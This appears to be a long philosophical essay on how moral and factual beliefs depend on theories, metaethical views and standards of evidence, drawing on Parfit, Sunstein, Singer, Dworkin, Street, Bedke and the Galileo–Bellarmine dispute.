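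The last case is Parfit's. Mary has a rare condition. If she has a child in winter, the child will have serious ailments but a life worth living. If she waits until summer, she will have a different, healthy child. She chooses winter because a summer pregnancy would be mildly inconvenient. As a utilitarian, Leah could say that Mary has produced less well-being than she could have. Under contractualism, it is hard to find anyone with a complaint, because the winter child would otherwise never have existed and the summer child does not exist. Some contractualists answer that Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever it turns out to be, but they still have to explain how the winter child could make that complaint.

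If Leah had given up utilitarianism without replacing it, all ten verdicts would have lost their support. Contractualism, which she adopted, gives new support to at least four. If she had become a rule consequentialist instead, she would still have changed her mind about the surgeon, and probably about the broadcast, but she could have gone on criticising Mary. So how much would change if someone gave up a moral theory depends partly on what she would believe instead.

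### Agreeing on one level and not the other

Suppose two members of a panel on sentencing both think that the only good reason to punish people is to prevent crime. One recommends three years for burglary and the other recommends one year, because they disagree about whether the longer sentence would deter more burglars. We can ask each what she would recommend if the other were right about deterrence. If they swap recommendations, their disagreement is about facts, and better crime figures could settle it.

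A third member also recommends three years, because he thinks burglars deserve that sentence. He and the first member reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, as Paul and Ines did when they opposed the congestion charge. Evidence that long sentences deter nobody would change only the first member's mind.

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on an outcome, and often on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any general theory. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein also uses the term for the reverse, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it implies. Almost everyone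 agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion.

His best example is the seven-member United States Sentencing Commission. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to differences in crime. So the commission adopted no general theory of punishment. It based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, and gave specific reasons where it departed from them.

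Sunstein thinks such agreements suit courts especially well, because judges have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who do not share their views. The agreements also make defeat easier to accept, since the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". He admits that agreement does not make an outcome right. The sentences the commission averaged may have reflected ignorance or prejudice.

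Agreement on a verdict is weak evidence that people share the moral commitments behind it, and they may stop agreeing when they learn new facts. If biologists found that a rare beetle had no medical use and that its ecosystem would do just as well without it, only the people who believe in obligations to nature would still have their reason to protect it.

Sunstein points out that a person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, just as she can know that snow melts without being able to explain it. If she has no theory of why slavery is wrong, she can't be applying one when she judges that it is.

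### When a verdict conflicts with a principle

Suppose that Leah, while still a utilitarian, felt 95 per cent sure that the surgeon would be doing wrong. Given the facts of the case, act utilitarianism implies that he should kill the healthy person. As in Lewis's test for cruxes, she can't be surer of the theory than of what it implies, so her confidence in utilitarianism should be at most 5 per cent. By the same rule, if she was 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism, she should have been at least 90 per cent sure that the surgeon ought to kill. She has to decide whether to revise her confidence in the theory or in her verdict on the surgeon.

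Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named, is the most common answer among moral philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. We start with considered judgements, those we make when we are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that fit them, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less credible on reflection. In narrow reflective equilibrium, we only make our initial judgements more coherent. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred the wide version, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about psychology and what a person is.

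When a moral principle conflicts with a verdict about a case, we can revise either one, depending on how confident we are in the verdict and how well supported the principle is. Even the conviction that religious intolerance is wrong is only what Rawls called a provisional fixed point.

Daniels adds the condition that background theories must have some support that does not come from the judgements they are meant to confirm, so that the same support is not counted twice. Suppose someone thinks that nobody should be very badly off. She supports this with two claims, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. If she believes the second claim only because it leads to the conclusion she started with, the two claims give that conclusion no additional support.

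### Singer's objection

Singer (2005) argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* that judgements about cases do not deserve this much authority. His main example involves a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it right to throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most people think it wrong to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, even when that is the only way to stop it.

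The psychologist Joshua Greene suspected that the difference was emotional. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about such cases, and found that regions associated with emotion were more active when the harm was close-up and personal. The minority who approved of such harms took longer to answer than those who did not, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only by means such as hitting, pushing and strangling, so we evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence but not to flipping a switch. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing someone was available a million years ago. He concludes that there is probably no moral difference between the cases, and that we should push the stranger.

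Singer also rejects the comparison with science that he finds in Rawls. A physicist has to account for her observations, but a moral theory is an answer to the question of what we ought to do, and the right answer might conflict with every judgement we started with.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept much of this. Folke Tersman suggests that if evolution has distorted a judgement, we can leave it out at the start, or include it and then revise it in the light of Singer's argument. Singer expected this reply, and says he has no objection to a method wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary judgements, but that such a method is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method still rules out deciding in advance that some class of judgements is justified or should not count. This is a good defence of the method, though it leaves open whether the footbridge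 judgement should survive.

A more serious difficulty is that Singer himself needs an intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this a rational intuition and compares it to an axiom of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced it, because natural selection gave us little concern for strangers as such. Even if that is right, a belief is not true just because evolution fails to explain it, and Singer admits it is hard to say what makes a moral judgement rational.

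His explanation also covers only some verdicts. It may account for our reluctance to push the stranger, but in the broadcast case nobody touches the man receiving the shocks, and many people would still stop the match. Someone who wants to dismiss that judgement needs a different explanation of where it comes from.

Still, there are other reasons to be wary of judgements about unusual cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of such cases affected even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Hurka, who thinks moral theory should usually start from everyday judgements, allows that we may have grounds to doubt them if we can't find any principle behind them. It is hard to find one behind the footbridge judgement. One proposal was that we may not use a person merely as a means. But most people would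 also switch the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, where only hitting the large stranger would stop it, and that uses him as a means too.

It seems reasonable to let a confident verdict count against a principle unless there is a specific reason to distrust the verdict. There is some reason to distrust the footbridge judgement, but much less to distrust the judgement that gratuitous torture is wrong.

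### The repugnant conclusion

A well-known example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with more total well-being. Suppose world A has a million people, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of 100 million. World Z has 100 million people, each with a well-being of 3, so their lives are barely worth living. The total in Z is 300 million, so the total view implies that Z is better.

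Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many philosophers regard it as a refutation of the total view. Others, including Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept it. Huemer supports it with an argument that does not assume the total view. He adds a third world, A+, in which the million people from A each have 101 and there are another 99 million people with 1 each. The argument has three premises:

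1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average (3 instead of 2) and no inequality.
3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

So to avoid the repugnant conclusion, a person has to reject one of these premises as well as the total view. She could reject the first by adopting the average view, on which the better outcome is the one with the higher average well-being. But suppose a million people are in agony, at −100 each, and we add another million at −90. The average rises to −95, so on this view we have made things better by creating a million more people in agony.

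If someone is 90 per cent sure that Z is not better than A, her uncertainties about the three premises of Huemer's argument must add up to at least 0.9, so her average confidence in them can be no more than 70 per cent. Some people will accept that easily, perhaps because they were never sure that adding extra people makes an outcome better. Others will find that they are surer of the premises than of their reaction to Z.

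People who accept the conclusion often say that our reaction to Z is unreliable because nobody can imagine 100 million lives, so we compare one drab life with one excellent life instead. That is a specific reason for distrust, like Singer's about the footbridge, but it isn't decisive. Some people understand the numbers and still think that no quantity of barely worthwhile lives could make up for the loss of the excellent ones. Given what we would have to give up to accept the alternatives, the repugnant conclusion alone probably doesn't refute the total view, though it is still evidence against it.

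### Calling a verdict merely derived

Calling a verdict merely derived implies that it has no support apart from the theory behind it. We can test this by asking whether the person who holds the verdict would give it up if she gave up the theory, and whether she would accept the opposite verdict if she discovered that the theory implied it.

Leah's belief that a well-off person should give away most of her income, rather than a tenth, probably passes both tests. She worked it out from utilitarianism and some facts about charities, and she would correct it if she found a mistake in the calculation. Her belief that gratuitous torture is wrong fails both. She kept it when she stopped being a utilitarian, and she would have rejected utilitarianism if it had turned out to permit such torture.

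Many people similarly react to Z as soon as they hear the case, without consulting any theory, and some give up the total view because of that reaction. A judgement about a single comparison between two imaginary worlds can therefore be foundational for someone, while the theory they reject because of it was derived from other judgements.

A map of Leah's beliefs should list the verdict on torture as a premise, just as a map of Ruth's beliefs would have listed D3 as a premise if she had simply felt certain of it in the farmyard. If the verdict was also one of Leah's reasons for accepting utilitarianism, the map should show that.

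## Whether moral judgements depend on a view of what morality is

Ruth believes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion (M). Deleting M removed nothing else from her map, but her moral views might still depend on it. If somebody convinced her that no such facts exist, she might decide that buying the chicken can't be wrong after all, or she might keep her moral views as they are.

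People who accept M are moral realists. Some are naturalists, who think moral facts are ordinary facts, such as facts about what makes lives go well. Others are non-naturalists, who think moral properties exist but can't be reduced to natural ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Non-Naturalism*). Expressivists think that someone who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Constructivists such as Rawls think there are moral truths, but that they depend on a procedure for choosing principles or, in other versions, on the values people already have. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts, so no moral claim is true.

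In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent error theory.

### Why a change of metaethics might change nothing else

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that no discovery about what morality is could by itself give Ruth a reason to change her verdicts. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) argued against people he called external sceptics, whom he defined as denying that morality contains objective truths "from premises that are not themselves evaluative" (quoted in Otsuka 1996).

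Suppose Ruth says that cruelty is objectively wrong. Otsuka takes this to mean that cruelty is wrong and would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Dworkin argues that the second of these claims is also a moral one. Someone who denies it thinks that cruelty would become acceptable if everyone approved of it, and the natural way to argue with them is to talk about the victims.

In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin says that metaphysical theories about what exists "can have nothing to do with the case". He considers someone who thinks morality is bunk because there is no God. That conclusion follows only if a god alone could have moral authority. The sceptic relies on this premise without noticing it, and it is itself a moral theory.

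Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, reaches much the same conclusion starting from an opposing view. He thinks an expressivist can say everything about cruelty that a realist says. When he says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we all approved of it, he is expressing disapproval of kicking dogs in that imagined world as well as in ours. For him, the dog's pain makes the kicking wrong, and the pain does not depend on anyone's attitude. A person could switch between Dworkin's view and Blackburn's without changing any moral judgement.

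Error theory is harder to fit into this picture, since an error theorist says that nothing is wrong. Dworkin answers that if nothing is wrong then everything is permissible, which is itself an extreme moral view. But "permissible" is also a moral term, and an error theorist rejects all such terms. Similarly, someone who rejects astrology denies both that Mars favours June weddings and that Mars opposes them, without doing any astrology. This reply seems right to me, so at least one view about morality can conflict with moral beliefs without being a moral view. Dworkin's position is more plausible for claims such as "there is no God", which have no bearing on whether cruelty is wrong until someone adds a premise.

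### Why it might change almost everything

Parfit held a premise of this kind. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, attributes to him the belief that if there are no non-natural facts, nothing matters. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that natural facts are the wrong kind of thing to be reasons. The fact that a man in a burning hotel will survive only if he jumps is different in kind from the fact that he ought to jump, and Parfit thought that without facts of the second kind the man would have no reason to do anything. For someone who agrees, a great many other beliefs depend on M. Naturalists and expressivists think Parfit's premise is false, and that the man's wish to live, or the value of his life to him, is reason enough for him to jump.

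Sharon Street's argument, from a 2006 paper on evolution and realism, runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, it favoured ancestors who cared for their children.
2. If moral facts are independent of what anyone values, then either selection had nothing to do with those facts or it favoured ancestors who could detect them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them.
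4. The other possibility is poor science. Caring for children spread because it left more surviving children, and we can explain that without mentioning moral facts.
5. So if realism is true, we have little reason to trust our moral judgements.

Street is surer that we know some moral truths than that realism is true, so she gives up realism. If moral truths depend on what we value, it is no coincidence that our values fit them. But a realist who accepts every step of Street's argument has to become a sceptic about nearly all their own moral judgements. This is the opposite of what Parfit thought, which was that we would lose our moral judgements by giving up realism.

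Realists often reply that selection influenced some moral judgements more than others, an argument Scarfone (2024) develops in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*. Singer relied on a similar division when he rejected the usual judgement about the footbridge case. If the division is sound, a realist has to give up only part of her moral view, but she still needs to show that the judgements she keeps have a better source.

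David Enoch, a non-naturalist, argues from moral premises to a conclusion about metaethics. Suppose two friends are spending an afternoon together, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. Neither preference deserves special weight, so they should compromise or toss a coin. Suppose instead that one wants to watch a dogfight and the other thinks it would be cruel. The friend who objects should not offer to toss a coin. If moral judgements were only reports of preferences, this would be the same kind of conflict as the first, and she should offer to compromise or toss a coin. Enoch concludes that moral judgements are not reports of preferences.

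This is a strong argument against that crude view, and it shows that someone can draw a moral conclusion from a metaethical theory by adding a moral premise, here that we should be impartial between conflicting preferences. It is less effective against Blackburn, who can say that the rule of impartiality covers tastes in entertainment but not attitudes to cruelty, and that this distinction is another moral judgement he is entitled to make. Enoch would presumably ask why attitudes to cruelty are exempt if no fact makes either kind of attitude correct.

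### Bedke's test

The philosopher Matthew Bedke proposes a way to find out whether people's moral beliefs depend on non-natural facts. Suppose people learned, from a source they had every reason to trust, that there are no such facts, but torture still hurt as much as before. Bedke's test is whether they would stop thinking torture is wrong.

Most people would probably say that they would keep their moral judgements if they learned that there were no non-natural facts. Bedke argues that if moral judgements were beliefs about such facts, people should give them up, just as someone who learns that there are no ghosts should stop believing that one lives in her attic. This is an imagined deletion test, and like naming a crux, it works only if the person predicts her own reaction correctly.

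Bedke argues that people who really are non-naturalists face a dilemma. Either their moral views depend on what the non-natural realm is like, which is immoral, or they don't, which is irrational. Hayward explains the charge of immorality with the example of a non-naturalist and her partner. Because non-natural facts have no effect on anything we experience, she must allow that she could know everything about him and their life together and still be wrong to think that he matters. Hayward regards that attitude as a kind of betrayal.

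Owen is 80 per cent confident that there are non-natural moral facts, and he is certain that nothing could be wrong without them. By Lewis's test for cruxes, he can be at most 80 per cent confident that torture is wrong. It does seem a moral failing to have that much doubt about whether torture is wrong because of a doubt about metaphysics. But if he says he is 99.9 per cent sure that torture is wrong and keeps his other beliefs the same, he contradicts himself.

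The non-naturalist can avoid this problem by being less than certain that wrongness requires non-natural facts. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that no such facts exist and only a 0.1 per cent chance that torture isn't wrong. So the probability that torture isn't wrong, given that there are no non-natural facts, is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5 per cent. If he learned that there were none, he would still be at least 99.5 per cent sure that torture was wrong. This position is consistent and decent, but it makes him a non-naturalist only provisionally, because he expects some other account of wrongness to be correct if non-natural facts don't exist.

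Enoch reaches a similar conclusion in his reply to Bedke. He compares the conditional "if there are no non-natural facts, torture isn't wrong" to what philosophers call junk knowledge. Suppose a man says, "If that cigar is Cuban, I'm a monkey's uncle." If he then learns that the cigar is Cuban, he takes back the conditional rather than concluding that he is a monkey's uncle. A non-naturalist can likewise accept the conditional about torture now and drop it if she learns that there are no non-natural facts. I suspect most non-naturalists would do this, though Bedke could say that they were never wholly committed to the conditional.

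Camil Golub questions the source in the thought experiment. Golub argues that if moral reasoning is our only way of finding out about moral facts, nobody could discover that torture lacks the property of wrongness without finding a good moral argument for torture, and being open to arguments is not immoral. This is persuasive if the moral facts turn out to be different from what we thought, but it helps less if there turn out to be no moral facts, since the case for that would come from metaphysics.

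Richard Yetter Chappell, whose *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* defends non-naturalism, thinks critics misread what realists say about reasons. On his view, torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim. A non-naturalist adds only an account of what wrongness is, and she can care about the victim for the victim's sake. This answers the objection that non-naturalists care about the wrong thing, but it doesn't settle what they should believe if there were no non-natural property of wrongness.

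Other defenders point out that people who reject non-naturalism face the problem too. Someone who thinks wrongness is simply the property of reducing happiness must decide what to believe if a trusted source tells her that torture increases happiness. If everyone with a theory of wrongness faces some version of this question, Bedke has no special objection to non-naturalism, but his test becomes more useful because we can apply it to all such theories.

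### Ruth becomes an expressivist

Suppose Ruth reads Blackburn and gives up M. The table sorts some of her beliefs by what happens next.

| Ruth's belief as a realist | After she becomes an expressivist |
|---|---|
| Cruelty is wrong | Stays |
| Cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it | Stays |
| Buying the chicken is wrong | Stays, if expressivists can explain moral arguments |
| She should defer to people who understand ethics better than she does | Shifts |
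| Well-informed people who reason carefully should end up agreeing | Shifts |
| If she is unsure whether a hen's suffering matters, there is an answer to discover | Shifts |
| The government should ban the chicken in all schools, whatever their governors think | Depends on a bridging premise |
| It is worth making sacrifices to do what is right | Depends on a bridging premise |

Ruth objects to cruelty because of what it does to people and animals, and she still knows what it does to them. She now thinks that when she calls cruelty wrong, she is expressing her opposition to it, and she opposes it as much as ever.

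Her verdict on the chicken is less secure, because she reached it by argument. One step was something like "If it is wrong to cause serious harm for a small benefit, it is wrong to buy this chicken." A person can accept that sentence without disapproving of anything, so "wrong" does not seem to express disapproval there. But the argument fails unless the word means the same thing throughout. Peter Geach raised this problem in the 1960s and credited the idea to Gottlob Frege. Blackburn once answered that the conditional expresses disapproval of condemning the harm without condemning the purchase. Critics replied that this would be a moral fault, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and denying its conclusion is a logical mistake. Expressivists have since offered more elaborate answers. If none of them works, Ruth is like Carlson's physicist who rejects calculus. She can keep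 both F2 and D3 but can no longer explain how one leads to the other.

Deference is different. As a realist, she could treat a wise friend like a doctor, as someone more likely to be right about a fact. She can still defer to him about how hens live, or about whether her views are consistent. But to defer to him about whether a hen's suffering matters at all, she now needs a reason to want her attitudes to be more like his. She may have one, perhaps because she admires how he treats people, but his opinion no longer counts as evidence in the way a diagnosis does. The change may be small in practice, since many realists also feel uneasy about adopting a moral view purely on someone else's word.

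Her expectations about agreement also change. If two people know all the relevant facts and reason faultlessly, yet disagree about F1, a realist will usually suspect that one of them has missed something. Ruth now has to allow that neither has. She will still say that the one who dismisses the hens is mistaken, which expresses her opposition to his view. She may still want agreement, because the governors have to decide what to order for lunch, but she has less reason to think that further inquiry would produce it.

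The change also affects how Ruth understands moral uncertainty. Before, she could be 70 per cent sure that a hen's suffering matters and treat this like any other estimate. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that expressivists have trouble saying what the 70 per cent measures. A person can be quite certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong, so certainty and importance vary separately. But a desire or a feeling of disapproval seems to vary only in strength. Blackburn's approach suggests that Ruth is unsure whether she would still care about hens if she were better informed and more imaginative. She could investigate that by spending time on a farm, though the question is now partly about herself.

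The last two rows depend on what else Ruth believes. Giving up moral facts should make someone more tolerant, as many people think, only if it is wrong to impose a view on others when no fact makes it correct, which is itself a moral principle. Ruth should stop supporting the ban if she accepts that principle, but otherwise she can go on supporting it. The sacrifices depend in the same way on Parfit's premise that nothing matters without independent moral facts. If she accepts it, giving up M also conflicts with F1, F2 and S, and she would lose D3 and D4 with them. Her only remaining derived beliefs would be the factual ones, that hens suffer and that industrial farming causes great suffering. So M has a load of zero for one person and close to the maximum for another with the same verdicts. A questioner can find out which is true of someone by asking them whether anything could be wrong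 if M were false.

### Which views philosophers hold together

We might hope to learn how much depends on a metaethical view by seeing which other views go with it. PhilPapers published correlations between the answers that 931 philosophers gave to its 2009 survey, where 0 means that two answers are unrelated and 1 means that they always go together. Moral realism correlated with the view that laws of nature are more than regularities (0.33), realism about science (0.32), and the view that truth is correspondence to reality (0.29). Moral anti-realism correlated with naturalism about philosophical method (0.29).

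Econlib (2010) picked out two larger correlations from the same survey. Moral realism correlated at 0.57 with cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and at 0.42 with the view that aesthetic value is objective. Econlib found 0.57 surprisingly low for two views so close in meaning. It is low partly because error theorists accept cognitivism but reject realism. If philosophers had split evenly on both moral realism and aesthetic value, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that 71 per cent of moral realists thought aesthetic value objective, against 29 per cent of anti-realists.

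None of these correlations shows that one view depends on another. Hardly anyone bases their belief that cruelty is objectively wrong on a belief that sunsets are objectively beautiful, or the reverse. A general preference for realist theories would produce the same correlation, and so would having had a certain kind of teacher. Even if one view did support the other, the correlation could not show which was the supporting one. These correlations are also between metaethical views and other abstract views, so even a strong one would not show whether someone who changed her metaethics would change her mind about torture.

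A weak correlation between two beliefs does not prove that they are independent. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 59 per cent of atheist philosophers in the 2020 survey were moral realists, against 62 per cent of all respondents. Atheists were two-thirds of the respondents, so it is fairer to compare them with everyone else, of whom about 68 per cent must be realists. The gap is still modest. But for the few people who think that only a god could make anything wrong, moral realism may depend entirely on belief in God, and an average over all respondents would not show this.

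Changes over time are more informative. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, rose by about 4 points relative to cognitivism. On the same measure, support for consequentialism fell by 4 points and support for leaving the trolley on its course rose by 6. Support for most other views changed by less than 2 points. However, these are totals for the whole group, so the people who changed their metaethical views may not be the ones who changed their minds about the trolley.

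### Experiments that prompt realism or relativism

Two pairs of experiments have tried to influence people's metaethical views and then observed their behaviour. In Young and Durwin's *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012), a canvasser stopped 138 people near subway stations in Boston to raise money for poor children. He asked 46 of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong" wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". The remaining 47 heard neither question. People who had heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either other group.

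In the second experiment, 200 people online said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, though no money changed hands. Among the 191 whose answers Young and Durwin analysed, the average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after a milder anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The difference between the realist and anti-realist groups was about a third of a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The realist group's average was higher because more of them offered the full $20, not because more of them offered something. About 80 per cent of that group offered a donation, compared with 90 per cent of each of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

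Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak ran the other pair, published in 2013. According to *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, people prompted with objectivism were less likely than people prompted with subjectivism to cheat in a lottery or to say they would be willing to steal.

The donation experiments probably did not change anybody's metaethics. All but one of the people in Boston who were asked the realist or the anti-realist question agreed with it, and so did 195 of the 200 online. Young and Durwin chose uncontroversial wording because they thought ordinary people accept parts of both views. The realist question may therefore have worked simply by reminding people that some things are wrong. The anti-realist question is the better test of dependence. If people's generosity depended on a belief in moral facts, questioning that belief should have made them less generous, but in both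 experiments the anti-realist group gave about as much as the control group. The experimenters also did not measure whether anyone's moral judgements changed. The canvasser got people to agree that helping poor children was worthwhile before he asked for money, so the groups differed in how readily they acted on that judgement.

There is little evidence on whether these findings replicate. Young and Durwin say that canvassers who did not know the hypothesis got the same basic pattern. Both papers appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. FORRT, a research-methods group, keeps a list of replications, and in November 2026 neither paper was among the 58 studies listed from that journal. Perhaps nobody has tried to replicate them, or the list is incomplete. Of the 38 listed studies with a recorded result, 20 had only failed replications and 11 had only successful ones, though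 researchers may choose to repeat findings they already doubt.

Young and Durwin cited an experiment in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. *Do Moral Reminders Reduce Cheating?* (Verschuere, 2018) reports that 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants and did not find the effect. The experiment used a moral reminder, not a metaethical claim, so the failed replication doesn't refute the later experiments. But if the realist question worked mainly as a reminder, there is less reason to expect its effect to replicate.

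Bush and Moss (2020) ask the more basic question of whether studies of this kind measure ordinary people's metaethical beliefs at all. Someone who agrees that there are no absolute right answers might mean something a realist could also accept, such as that moral questions are hard, that people will always disagree about them, or that we should be slow to condemn other cultures.

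## Standards of evidence and the beliefs they license

A standard of evidence is a rule about which sources or methods to believe, such as "trust peer-reviewed studies" or "trust scripture". For example, how much people should conclude from the experiments on realism and generosity depends on how much they trust published psychology. People seldom mention their standards when they list their reasons. If someone asks Ruth why she thinks hens suffer, she will probably describe what a study found. The reliability of research is on her map, as E1, only because her colleague kept asking questions.

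A woman who sees a lake normally just believes that there is a lake, and in believing it she trusts her eyes. She doesn't first reason that her eyes are reliable and that they show a lake. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, follow the philosopher William Alston in treating such trust as a practical commitment, which people rarely notice until somebody disagrees with them. Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, gives the example of two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year. They look it up in a record book. If one of them asked why anybody should trust the book, the other would think the question too bizarre to answer. They couldn't settle the argument without trusting the book, though neither uses its reliability as a premise.

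A map of someone's beliefs about one topic shows only a few of the beliefs that depend on a standard of evidence. Ruth's trust in research supports her beliefs about hens, and probably those about vaccines, reading lessons and the climate. These beliefs share no other premise, but all of them would change if she lost that trust.

### Two hundred claims from one source

Suppose Nadia has learned 200 claims from popular books about psychology experiments, and would have given each claim even odds before reading them. She thinks such books are nine times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds on each claim rise to 9 to 1, so she is 0.9 confident in each and should expect about 20 to be false. Then she learns that the books are only twice as likely to report a true claim as a false one. Her confidence in each claim should fall to 0.67, and she should expect about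 67 to be false. She has learned nothing that distinguishes one claim from another, so she can't tell which ones are false.

The standard has a swing of only 0.23 on any one claim, a third of the swing that Ines's belief about traffic has on her view of the congestion charge. Over 200 claims the swings add up to about 47, which is the number of extra errors Nadia should expect. If she had mapped her reasons for just one claim, the standard would have looked fairly unimportant.

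The errors also tend to occur together. If Nadia thinks that 9 and 2 are equally likely to be the right factor, she should expect 43 false claims on average. But the actual number will probably be near 20 or near 67, because the quality of the source affects every claim at once, and reading more books of the same kind will not protect her from this.

A claim survives the change best if something else supports it.

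| What else supports the claim | Confidence if the factor is 9 | Confidence if the factor is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Another book that copied the first | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| An independent source with a factor of 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| An independent source with a factor of 9 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If 40 of the 200 claims belong in the last row and the other 160 in the first, Nadia should now expect about 2 of the 40 and about 53 of the 160 to be false. Ruth's belief that hens suffer has independent support of this kind, since she has seen hens in distress.

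Many readers of psychology have had to make a similar revision. When the Ten Commandments experiment failed to replicate, anyone who had believed the original result lost one belief. A pattern of failures, like the one in FORRT's list, matters more because it gives Nadia a reason to lower the factor, even though she can't work out its value from the pattern. Lowering it reduces her confidence even in findings that nobody has tried to repeat, whether they concern memory, advertising or bringing up children.

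She learned about the failed replications from journals too. If she stopped trusting journals altogether, she would have no reason to believe those reports. It makes more sense to adopt a narrower standard that gives extra weight to results several laboratories have obtained independently. Her trust in published studies was at least partly derived, since it depended on her expectation that other researchers who repeated the work would get the same result.

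### Galileo and Bellarmine

The dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine is a harder case. In 1610 Galileo published his first discoveries with the telescope, and he later argued that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, thought the Bible said otherwise. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book on the subject.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty asked what makes scripture anything less than an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. He thought that the two men had different "grids" for deciding what was relevant, and that we find Galileo's more rational because we inherited it. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher who opposes relativism, replied that Bellarmine's standards may have been the same as ours. He calls a standard fundamental if its correctness can't be derived from the correctness of other standards. Observation,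 deduction and induction are his main examples. He gives two arguments that Bellarmine's trust in scripture was derived:

1. Bellarmine used the ordinary standards even when he consulted the Bible. He read it with his eyes, expected it to say the same thing the next day, and deduced what it implied.
2. If trust in scripture had been fundamental for him, he would have needed a rule for conflicts, such as that observation wins on Earth and scripture wins in the sky. But he believed his eyes when they showed him a half moon, so this rule would have been arbitrary.

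Boghossian concludes that Bellarmine must have thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God.

The first argument confuses depending on something to learn a claim with depending on it as a reason to believe the claim. Bellarmine needed his eyes to find out what the Bible said, but they weren't his reason for believing it. Similarly, a woman may need a telephone to hear her sister's news, but she believes the news because she trusts her sister.

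The second argument has drawn more criticism. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane objects that fundamental standards can conflict without making a person incoherent, since observation sometimes conflicts with induction and we weigh one against the other. Boghossian answers that he was objecting to the arbitrary line between Earth and sky rather than to conflict itself.

Bellarmine seems to have had a reason for drawing the line where he did. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that he looked through a telescope himself and asked the Jesuit astronomers for their opinion, contrary to the story that he refused to look. He accepted what Galileo had seen. But astronomers had known since antiquity that incompatible models could fit the same observations. Galileo found that Venus has a full cycle of phases, like the Moon, which counted against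 the old models with Venus circling the Earth. Tycho Brahe's newer model predicted the same phases, with the planets circling the Sun and the Sun circling a stationary Earth. So Bellarmine could trust his eyes about the half moon and still doubt that observation could show whether the Earth moves.

Bellarmine (1615), in his *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*, written to a priest who had defended Copernicus, distinguished showing that a moving Earth would account for the appearances from showing that the Earth really moves. If someone truly demonstrated that it moves, he would rather say that we had misunderstood the Bible than that the demonstrated claim was false. But he doubted that such a demonstration existed, and thought that in case of doubt one should keep to the Church Fathers' reading.

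His caution was reasonable, but Galileo's observations were still evidence for Copernicus's model. Someone who thought the three models equally likely, and took the phases of Venus to rule out Ptolemy's, should have raised the probability of Copernicus's from a third to a half. Observations that Copernicus's and Tycho's models both predicted could not have raised it further.

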